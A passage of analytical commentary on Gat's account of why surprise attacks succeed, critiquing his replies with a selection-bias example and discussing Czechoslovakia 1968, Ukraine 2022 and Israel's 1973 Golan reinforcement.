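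Gat concludes that biased or closed-minded analysts cannot explain the pattern, because surprise succeeded whether the analysts were good or bad. He puts more weight on the number of possible innocent explanations for a visible buildup. The enemy may be bargaining, holding an exercise, impressing its own public or preparing to defend itself. Such explanations are often right, since most buildups do not end in war.

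One objection is that historians have overlooked failed attempts, but he replies that they know the century's wars too well to have missed any. Another is that attackers wait until the defender is unready. He replies that it is still astonishing that every attack succeeded.

The second reply is weak. Suppose governments prepare 20 surprise attacks. In seven cases the defender notices and mobilizes, so the attacker calls off the attack. The other 13 attacks succeed. The record of attacks would then be 13 successes out of 13, although analysts gave effective warning in seven of the 20 cases. Historians might even list those seven as false alarms. Nobody knows how many such cases there were, but attackers who watch for mobilization would produce a perfect record even against fairly good analysts.

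The list also depends on what counts as the start of a war. It omits Germany's 1940 invasions of Norway and the Netherlands, which brought those countries into the war and which Whaley includes among his cases. Even if the list were complete, 13 successes out of 13 would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 75 percent.

Comparing cases that all ended the same way also cannot show which causes matter. If biased analysts contributed to all 13 surprises, the comparison would not reveal it.

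Gat's evidence suggests that no analyst, human or machine, should expect to become certain of an attack by studying a visible buildup. Sometimes the attacker has not yet decided whether to attack. According to Daniel and Herbig, the Soviet Union held exercises around Czechoslovakia for much of the summer of 1968 so that it could either invade or back down, and it decided at the last minute. For most of that summer, even a perfect analyst could have given only a probability of invasion. Gat's exception is the American warning about Ukraine in 2022, which included an exact date. He thinks this points to an inside source rather than better reasoning about the buildup.

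He does not conclude that warning is useless. In early October 1973, Israel sent another armored brigade to the Golan Heights, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177, even though military intelligence still thought war unlikely. Gat credits this reinforcement, along with an earlier decision to station a reserve brigade closer to the front, with saving the Golan. Israel acted on what the Syrian army could do, without first settling what it intended. Copple similarly urges military planners to act on ambiguous warnings. A machine that could accurately estimate an enemy's strength would help with such decisions even if it judged intentions no better than the analysts of 1973.
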